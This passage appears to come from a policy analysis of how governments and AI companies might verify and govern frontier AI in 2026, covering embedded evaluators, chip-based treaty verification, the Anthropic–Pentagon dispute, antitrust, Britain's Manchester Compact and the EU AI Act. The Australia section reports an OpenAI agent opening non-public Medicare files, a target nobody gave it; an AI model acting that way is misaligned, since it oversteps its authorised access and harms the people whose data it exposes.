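The banks also get far more examiners. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that the team will spend most of its time keeping up with what it receives. But more examiners don't guarantee success. JPMorgan Chase had dozens of resident examiners in 2012, when it lost about $6 billion on trades in its London office.

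Foreign governments can read what METR publishes, including its account of what it couldn't see. This gives METR's arrangement an advantage over bank supervision that matters internationally, since bank examiners' reports are mostly secret.

### Why a treaty needs more

Anthropic could end METR's access, and OpenAI's dispute with Apollo shows how a company can also disappoint its inspectors without ending their access. Either company would suffer some embarrassment. A treaty could impose a larger penalty by treating refused access as evidence of a breach, which would release the other parties from their own promises.

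Inspectors who need an invitation may also soften what they write. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but say that worry about discouraging companies from calling in outsiders after future incidents influenced their judgement in drafting and redaction. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that evaluators know their privileged access involves a trade-off. Inspectors with a treaty right to return would have less reason to worry about discouraging invitations.

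Foreign inspectors would face much stronger objections about secrecy. Anthropic withholds its model architecture even from an American non-profit whose staff have signed binding agreements. Under American export rules, a Chinese inspector might also need a licence to read the code. The inspectors' own security is another concern, since METR had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

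The Chemical Weapons Convention protects industrial secrets through "managed access", which lets a site cover sensitive displays and log off its computers before inspectors enter. This works when inspectors are looking for chemicals, but inspectors at an AI company would be there to examine the computers.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an early 2026 pilot that is the closest thing so far to a shared inspection system. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models within the same month. Since four rivals accepted the same inspector, competition alone may not prevent a common system. But all four are American, and no Chinese developer is known to have admitted outside evaluators on comparable terms, so an agreement between the United States and China could not count on such access on the Chinese side.

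### What hardware can show and inspectors can add

Most proposals for how states could check each other's compliance start with computing hardware. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods. Some use evidence such as satellite images, customs data and electricity use, and need little or no cooperation from the state being checked. Others need that state's consent, including inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The rest depend on the chips, which could report their location or how they have been used.

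Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains how chips could help reveal a forbidden training run. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a record of its training, and inspectors would rerun small parts of that training to check whether they produced the same fingerprints. Inspectors would also track chip sales so that nobody could train a model on chips they didn't know about.

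In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose several overlapping checks: security features in chips, separate devices attached to the chips, and methods that rely on people, such as protection for whistleblowers. They warn that engineers have not yet built or thoroughly tested most of the technology. Embedded evaluators are one of the methods that rely on people, and unlike the new chips, they are already at work.

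Suppose a treaty limits training, and a declared data centre holds 100,000 chips. Over 90 days those chips can supply 216 million chip-hours. If the company's training records account for 190 million, the other 26 million are unexplained, enough to keep about 12,000 chips busy for the whole period. Hardware monitoring can detect that gap, but it can't easily show whether the chips were broken, serving customers or training a secret model. To find out, inspectors inside the company could compare schedules with electricity bills and question the engineers.

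Embedded evaluators could also check promises that don't depend much on the number of chips. A limit based on perplexity, as OpenAI has proposed, needs somebody to run the test on the real model. So does a rule that a new model may not immediately help to build its successor. A company can break either rule without buying more hardware. Hardware monitoring covers what embedded evaluators can't, because evaluators inside a company's declared offices won't find a data centre that its government has hidden elsewhere.

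Anthropic's delay would make a good small trial of treaty verification. METR's team could confirm that pretraining hasn't begun and publish how it knows, which would require Anthropic to share some information about its computing power that it normally treats as a trade secret. If Anthropic refused to share even that with inspectors it had chosen itself, governments would learn how hard a treaty limit would be to check. A more demanding trial would add an inspector from a foreign institute. METR already works with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, so two possible partners know its methods. However, an American company would probably want the US government's approval before admitting inspectors from either.

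## The home government between the company and other states

Only governments can sign treaties, and the US government can overrule what an American company has promised abroad. It did so in June 2026, when it suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. An American company therefore influences international agreements mainly through its own government. That government may adopt the company's position, reject it, or punish the company for holding it, and the Trump administration did each of these in 2026.

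### Bargaining abroad and at home

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described negotiation under these conditions as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with foreign governments, but they also need approval at home from the legislature, the agencies that will carry out the agreement, and any interest group strong enough to wreck it. Putnam called the set of agreements that would win this approval a "win-set". Two countries can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

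Suppose Washington and Beijing are negotiating how many foreign inspections a year their AI developers must accept. Beijing will accept at most six. US senators fear cheating and won't approve a treaty with fewer than eight, so no number satisfies both sides. Then the leading American developers, based on their experience with outside evaluators, tell the senators that five would be enough. If the senators believe them, the two countries can agree on five or six.

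A reluctant legislature can also help a negotiator. If the senators insisted on six, the American side could truthfully say that the Senate would reject five, leaving six as the only possible deal. A company that publicly accepts weak terms makes that argument harder to use.

Past treaties have depended heavily on domestic approval. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol 83–0 after DuPont and an industry alliance backed a worldwide limit on CFCs. In 1997 it voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that did not also require developing countries to limit their emissions, and President Clinton never submitted the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate. Senators would probably object just as strongly to an AI treaty that did not bind China.

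The president takes part at both levels, and Putnam pointed out that a chief negotiator can refuse a deal that both countries would otherwise approve. In the inspection example, the developers' advice would achieve nothing if the president didn't want a treaty.

### What Washington adopted

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release. He had revoked President Biden's order on AI 17 months earlier, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Newsday reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the new order.

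On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. NDTV Profit reported that he called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force.

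The accord adopts part of what Amodei had asked for. An external auditor resembles the embedded evaluators in his plan, although an auditor who visits once a year would learn much less than a team working inside the company. Amodei had also wanted talks with other governments and shared limits on the rate of progress, but controls, auditors and committees don't limit how fast a company develops its models.

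The accord could still help an international agreement, because six powerful companies have now accepted outside auditing in principle and would find it awkward to lobby against a treaty that required it. It could also hurt, because a president who doesn't want binding rules can point to the accord as proof that the industry already polices itself. The accord gives other governments no rights, so they can't demand an auditor's report or complain to a court if a company dismisses its auditor.

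### What Washington rejected

Two days after Amodei's September essay, Axios reported that Trump had rejected calls for AI guardrails. Trump wrote that the only guardrail needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day he signed the accord he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. He was therefore willing to adopt the companies' proposals on auditing but not those on speed.

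Trump took the same position abroad on 19 November, when he told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and wouldn't allow anything that stifled it. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the country back in its race with China. He conceded that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. At the meeting, Xi Jinping called for the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

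The United States held this position before the companies made their appeals. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reported that the United States was already rejecting AI rules in international bodies a year earlier, when Xi promoted a world AI organisation at the previous APEC summit. Between the two summits, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development should slow down. If agreement among the leading companies were enough to change American policy, a change should have been visible by November.

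Washington still accepts some international agreements on AI. Four days before Trump's speech, the United States and nine partners, including Britain, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* describes its aims as protecting sensitive technology, critical infrastructure and supply chains. The administration evidently accepts agreements that protect the American lead in AI and refuses those that might slow American progress. A company that wants an agreement on safety may therefore do better to begin with safety measures that also protect that lead, such as securing models against theft.

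### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, began over two restrictions on the military use of Claude. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed some offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

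The Pentagon said it didn't want to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the department had no wish to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. The dispute was therefore mostly about who decides which uses are allowed. Anthropic argued that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon thought that no supplier should be able to veto lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

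On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to accept. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

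The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including non-military business. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

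### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement law, Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful by 2–1, 25 September |
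| Main reason | The government was retaliating for public criticism | Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude |

Lin had already suspended the measures in March. In August she ruled that they violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but couldn't punish Anthropic for criticising it. The government had claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic has no access to the model once it is on military systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before approving it. She also found nothing in the law that let Hegseth order contractors to boycott the company.

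Thayer (2026) gave the opposing view of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He agreed that national security should not end judicial review, but thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

The appeals court in Washington had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the risk to Anthropic, a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", against having judges manage military procurement during a war.

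In September the court upheld that designation. Under the law, a supply chain risk includes the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that "manipulate" doesn't have to imply a bad motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. The majority didn't doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but said the law turned "on what Anthropic does, not why", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law covers, according to a report carried by Formosa Deportiva.

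The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in work for the department, but the ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. In October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November the government opposed the request. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

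### What the punishment teaches other companies

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. Lin's March order came within a month, so nobody can say how much damage the measures would have done if they had stayed in force. Anthropic's sales have grown strongly since.

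A rival may still decide that being less strict than Anthropic is to its advantage. In the earlier example of two developers, a rival that lost staff or sales for falling short of the leader made more safety effort. A government that rewards the less restrictive company reverses that incentive. If the leader makes an effort of 4 and the rival gains 1 for each unit by which it falls short, the rival's best response drops from 3 to 2.5. OpenAI's quick deal with the Pentagon looks like an example, although Amodei told his staff that the two had agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". However, a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

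The appeals court's reasoning also creates a problem for promises to other countries. Suppose several governments persuade American developers to train their models to refuse work on autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon considers some of that work lawful and necessary, it could treat the training as manipulation and exclude those developers from defence contracts. A company would then have to choose between its promise to those governments and its military business, unless the US government had accepted the same limit.

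The government's need for the technology gave Anthropic some protection. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was an early user of Claude Mythos Preview. Lin cited the government's interest in that model as a reason to doubt that officials really feared sabotage. A smaller developer with an ordinary model would have had less money for a long lawsuit and nothing the agencies urgently wanted.

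### When rivals may agree to slow down

Companies can't simply bypass a reluctant government by agreeing among themselves to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually condemn a bare agreement between competitors to reduce output without asking whether it had good effects, and a joint delay could resemble such an agreement.

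A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and said the society should take its argument to Congress. The government has also seen companies use joint delays to avoid safety improvements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled the case.

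Competitors have more freedom to share safety research or set technical standards, because courts weigh the benefits of that cooperation against the harm to competition. They can also jointly ask the government for a law. A conditional promise is riskier, because if Anthropic publicly offered to pause for as long as OpenAI did, and OpenAI accepted, a court might find that they had made an agreement even without signing anything.

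Government permission could take several forms:

- Congress could require every developer to wait, as Amodei proposes. The companies would be obeying a law and wouldn't need an agreement with each other.
- The president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, the same law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. He would have to find a threat to national defence, and the attorney general would have to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would do the job. Companies following the agreement would then have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.
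- The Justice Department could tell the companies in a letter that it didn't intend to sue. This is the easiest permission to obtain but the weakest, since customers and competitors could still sue for triple damages.

None of these would protect companies from competition authorities elsewhere. The European Union also bans agreements that restrict competition, with an exception for some that benefit consumers. An international slowdown arranged by companies would need clearance in each major market, which is another reason to have governments make the agreement.

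Antitrust law therefore gives Washington more control over the companies' proposals. The first two forms of permission normally need the president's cooperation, unless Congress overrides his veto, and he has promised never to stifle AI. ABC News lists his opposition among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, along with competition and the pursuit of profit.

### Who benefits from the leader's proposals

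A government may also distrust a company's advice because it suspects regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself. In October 2025, David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he said was harming start-ups.

The economic argument behind this is that fixed costs take up a larger share of a small company's sales. Suppose that safety reports, audits and lawyers cost every developer $10 million a year. That is about 0.01% of sales for Anthropic, at its run rate of $81 billion, but half of sales for a start-up that brings in $20 million. Rules like that could protect Anthropic from new competitors even if its executives believed in them.

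Supporters of regulation reply that a law can exempt small developers. California's SB 53 places most of its duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In the example, a company just above that threshold would pay 2% of its sales, which would hurt but would be unlikely to put it out of business. Amodei answered Sacks by pointing out that Anthropic had supported this exemption and had many start-ups among its customers.

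Exemptions deal well with the argument about fixed costs, but not with the worry that pacing rules protect the leader. If every large developer has to wait 90 days, whichever is ahead when the law takes effect keeps its lead for longer. Small developers might not object to that, but Google and Meta would have good reason to. A limit based on capability favors the leader less, because the most capable model reaches it first.

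Sacks fears that Anthropic will get the regulation it wants, whereas Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), fears that the industry will end up regulating itself. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, that the company can revise them when they get in its way, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market flotation. Karpf wants the government to set the rules, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already enforce existing law much more aggressively.

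Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises some junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, so he expects poorly paid evaluators to eventually apply for jobs at the company they inspect. He also doubts that evaluators would be independent if Anthropic's investors paid them as much as its staff. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal. METR refuses payment for risk assessments, which answers part of his objection, but evaluators may still want to join the company later.

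The other reply to both critics is that Anthropic makes sacrifices before it asks anyone else to. It admitted METR without a law requiring it, postponed pretraining its next model, and risked billions in revenue over the two limits on military use. A company that only wanted favourable rules from Washington would hardly have picked that last fight. However, the fight concerned how one customer could use Claude, not how fast Anthropic develops it. In February, Anthropic removed its promise to stop development unilaterally, before keeping that promise had ever required a serious sacrifice, and Karpf can fairly cite this as support for his view.

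Evidence for Sacks's objection would be fewer new developers appearing after laws like SB 53 take effect, start-ups avoiding growth past the revenue threshold, and Anthropic lobbying to narrow the exemptions. Evidence for Karpf's would be Anthropic supporting rules in general, then weakening or abandoning them once they would delay one of its own models.

Amodei's November proposal to let regulators stop highly capable models offers a way to test Karpf's prediction, because such a rule could block Anthropic's best model while a rival's weaker model stayed on sale. If Congress drafts a bill that includes this power, Anthropic's lobbying on the exact wording will be better evidence about the prediction than anything Amodei has published.

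## How allied and smaller powers respond

Most governments have no authority over what an American AI company does in its laboratories, and Trump's opposition to global rules means they can't expect Washington to act for them. In 2026, Britain cooperated with the companies and based a diplomatic proposal partly on what it learned from them. That year the European Union enforced its own law, and Australia sought redress after an American company's AI opened government files. Canada, France, India and others invested in alternatives to depend less on any one foreign supplier.

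### Britain and the Manchester Compact

Britain's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but it has no legal power to make a company submit a model for testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the institute relies on developers' goodwill.

That goodwill weakened in the autumn. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and an opposition leader, Ed Davey, questioned Burnham about it in Parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the reason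 given: "Because they're American companies." Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute regained access after 17 days, but British law would not prevent this from happening again.

Two months later Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact. He wants the G20 to agree on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office sets out:

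- People can control AI, can tell when it is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI benefits the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The institute is due to publish draft international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. According to Inc. Russia (2026), the standards will be voluntary and will cover the monitoring of advanced models, openness about automated research, and risk management. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) reports that Britain will then lead the G20 through 2027 and host its leaders in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year.

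Burnham conceded that the world couldn't wait until the summit to act. If the lead in capability keeps changing hands about every seven weeks, it will change about seven times before then. Open-weight models have recently lagged closed ones by four to seven months, so by the summit they should have passed today's best closed models.

The G20 usually works by consensus, so Trump can effectively veto anything the whole group would sign. The other members have acted without Washington before, adopting a declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025 while the United States boycotted the summit. A compact agreed that way would leave out the home state of most leading developers, so it would depend heavily on those developers choosing to follow it. Some might do so. Hassabis, for example, endorsed Burnham's call the same day and said he looked forward to working with governments, according to Ya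 Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). But the September episode suggests that the White House could stop even a willing company from keeping its promise.

### What Burnham took from the companies

In two phone calls on 28 November, Burnham asked Amodei and Hassabis what they were seeing in their own research, how worried they were about the pace and what governments should do. The institute's letter to him is dated 29 November, and he made his proposal on 30 November. The timing alone does not establish that the calls produced the Manchester Compact.

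The plan is older than the calls, however. On 22 September, Burnham committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for advanced AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). The next day his foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the UN Security Council that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency. Amodei's first essay on pacing had appeared by then, so the companies may have influenced the plan before the calls, but the summer's hacking incidents may have influenced it too.

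British commentators give more weight to events in late November. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, had to take services offline after a cyberattack that Burnham said was carried out with the help of AI tools. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) cites the journalist Tom Ough, who thinks it took that attack and the institute's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

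The companies' influence is easier to trace in the evidence for Burnham's warning. The table combines figures from Inc. Russia's summary of the letter, IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

| Evidence | Who produced it |
|---|---|
| The length of cyber tasks that models complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February every five months or less | AI Security Institute |
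| Current safety techniques have "significant limitations" | AI Security Institute |
| More AI-assisted cyberattacks were reported in November than in the previous six months together | National Cyber Security Centre |
| Claude did most of the work in 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic |
| Each OpenAI researcher directs agents doing nearly six working days' worth of work a day, up from about half a day early in the year | OpenAI |

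The institute measured the models' hacking skills itself and based its doubts about safeguards on three years of research. It relied much more on the companies for its most alarming claim, that AI may soon build its own successors with little human involvement, because that work happens inside their laboratories. Inc. Russia points out that many of the letter's statistics come from the developers' own assessments. OpenAI's figure, for instance, measures how much work the agents do, not how much of it is useful.

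de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, were open about how unsure they were. As the institute's directors, they told Burnham that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them, but that they "remain highly uncertain". A shortage of chips or new training data could slow progress, and so could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results.

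If Anthropic and OpenAI had refused to share their figures, Burnham could still have warned about cyberattacks and weak safeguards, but his claim about a tipping point would have been much harder to support. The companies therefore helped most by disclosing information. They could stop doing so, which is a good reason for a compact to require disclosure.

They had less influence over the compact's terms. Amodei wants a waiting period and the power to block models, but none of Burnham's four guardrails includes either. The institute wrote in October that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

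A leading developer is asking for stricter rules than a government that wants to restrain it. Burnham may be choosing terms that 20 or so governments might accept. But an institute that depends on invitations also has a reason not to upset its hosts. Outside evaluators at OpenAI admitted that worry about future invitations had affected their report. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow.

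Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, told IT Pro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. The institute would then not have to rely on developers' goodwill. However, a developer might release its models in Britain later, or not at all, particularly as Britain is a smaller market than the European Union.

### The European Union applies its law

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. It can demand documents and information. If those aren't enough, it can examine the model itself and ask for access to the source code. It can then require the company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw it from the market there.

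Last spring, Anthropic could keep the Commission waiting for Mythos, but the Commission has now sent its first binding requests for information. A developer that ignores a binding request, or answers it misleadingly, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

That limit is lower than it looks for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, because the Act uses sales from the previous financial year. Anthropic's 2025 sales were roughly $4.5 billion, so a fine imposed in 2026 could not exceed about $135 million, less than the company takes in per day at its present run rate of $81 billion. The limit will rise sharply in 2027, when it will be based on 2026 sales. Anthropic's third-quarter sales of $17 billion would alone add about $510 million to it. Until then, the power to withdraw a model from sale is the more serious threat.

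The Commission's authority depends on a company wanting to sell in Europe, so it has a weaker legal basis for examining a dangerous model that the developer keeps off the European market. A model used only inside the developer's laboratory may fall outside the Act altogether. British officials worry most about these models. The British institute warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and that some may never go on sale.

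Binding requests could still help an international agreement, because the Commission can ask every developer the same questions and compare the answers. Other governments would benefit only indirectly, since the Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and it can't simply pass Anthropic's replies to Japan or Canada. If the US government forbade an American company to answer, the company couldn't obey both it and the Commission.

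### Australia seeks redress

Australia had to respond to an AI company's failure. In one of the intrusions known by late September, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A parliamentary inquiry has taken up the case.

Until a government learns of such an intrusion, officials can't close the security gap the agent used, find out whether it accessed personal information or warn anyone affected. Australian law places the duty to report mainly on the victim. Under the Privacy Act, an organisation must notify people if a breach of the personal information it holds is likely to cause them serious harm. Operators of critical infrastructure must report the most serious cyberattacks within 12 hours of learning of them. These rules achieve little if only the company that runs the agent has noticed the intrusion.

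Australia would find it harder to punish the company. The federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. When an AI agent picks a target that nobody gave it, prosecutors would struggle to prove that about any employee. Australia can't easily hold the United States responsible either, since international law doesn't generally attribute a private company's conduct to its home state.

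Australia has made foreign technology companies accept domestic rules before. In 2021, Facebook blocked news in the country for about a week as parliament prepared to pass a law making online platforms pay news publishers. Facebook restored news after the government softened the bill, and the law passed. Parliament could also require AI developers to report any intrusion by their agents.

A shared rule would work better, though, because a developer can't know in advance which country its agent will break into. The EU's code gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, but they report to the Commission, so the rule doesn't help Australia. Amodei has asked for international reporting of serious incidents, and Burnham's second guardrail would require it. A government that has just been hacked has a strong reason to want such reporting, even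 if it cares little about distant risks.

### Reducing dependence on one supplier

Other governments are trying to depend less on the leading American AI companies. Before the disputes of 2026, Shamir and Khullar (2025) argued in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that governments had shifted their focus from shared safety rules to innovation, competition and "sovereignty", meaning national control over the AI a country relies on. At the G7 summit, Britain and Canada agreed on a partnership between their AI safety institutes and a memorandum with Cohere, a Canadian developer.

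Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at Davos in January 2026 that Canada was working with other democracies so that it wouldn't be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers". (Hyperscalers are the companies that own the largest data centres.) The next month, Canada and Germany launched an alliance to reduce their dependence on foreign technology.

In January, France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use models from the French company Mistral. In February, the Indian company Sarvam presented two models trained in India with government-supported computing power. The American order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June gave other countries another reason to develop or use domestic models.

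For everyday office work, a country can manage with a national model that is several months behind the best ones, but such a model may not be enough for defence against hackers. Two months after Sarvam's announcement, Indian payment companies were asking Anthropic for access to Mythos because they needed the best available model for finding software flaws. Japan sought access too, through an American minister.

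Open-weight models are a cheaper alternative, and no foreign government can withdraw a copy that somebody has already downloaded. Ough suggests that Britain build on them and greatly expand its data centres. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, both between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and the rest. His company distributes open models, so it benefits if governments agree with him, but it had also just used its own AI to defend itself against an AI attack.

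But several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that relies on them for each new version swaps one foreign supplier for another. An Abu Dhabi institute built the first version of K2 Think, released in 2025, by further training a model from China's Alibaba. The United Arab Emirates has also planned a one-gigawatt "Stargate" data-centre campus with American partners. It has hedged by dealing with both sides but still depends on imported chips.

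Hedging can make an agreement more or less likely. A country with its own developer has more expertise and something to offer in return for others' restraint, but it also has a company to protect. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the AI Act's binding rules for general-purpose models with self-regulation, when France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha were hoping to catch up with American rivals.

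An agreement also has to cover more developers as new suppliers emerge. In the earlier model of shared safety effort, the more rivals a leader has, the more of its extra effort they offset. The new suppliers may also be less careful. Mistral, which France and BNP Paribas have turned to, came last in the Future of Life Institute's safety index.

Smaller countries could share the cost of checking other people's models. Burnham has offered them the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, whose testing software several national institutes, including the American one, already use. The British institute's budget is about eight times that of its US counterpart, which gets about $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Joint testing doesn't guarantee access, but a company would find it harder to favour one government if several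 asked together through a single institute.

### The Security Council hears from the companies

On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and Delangue briefed the UN Security Council at a meeting chaired by the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. Altman said that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to evaluate and verify them, and international reporting of serious incidents.

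Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports the delegates' replies. Miliband said governments couldn't leave protecting the public to technology companies, and Barrot wanted an international framework. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also called for stronger regulation and cooperation across borders. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator. He wanted each government to build its own expertise, and he wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices.

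The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). The United States can veto a binding Security Council resolution, so the companies' requests had little chance of becoming one.

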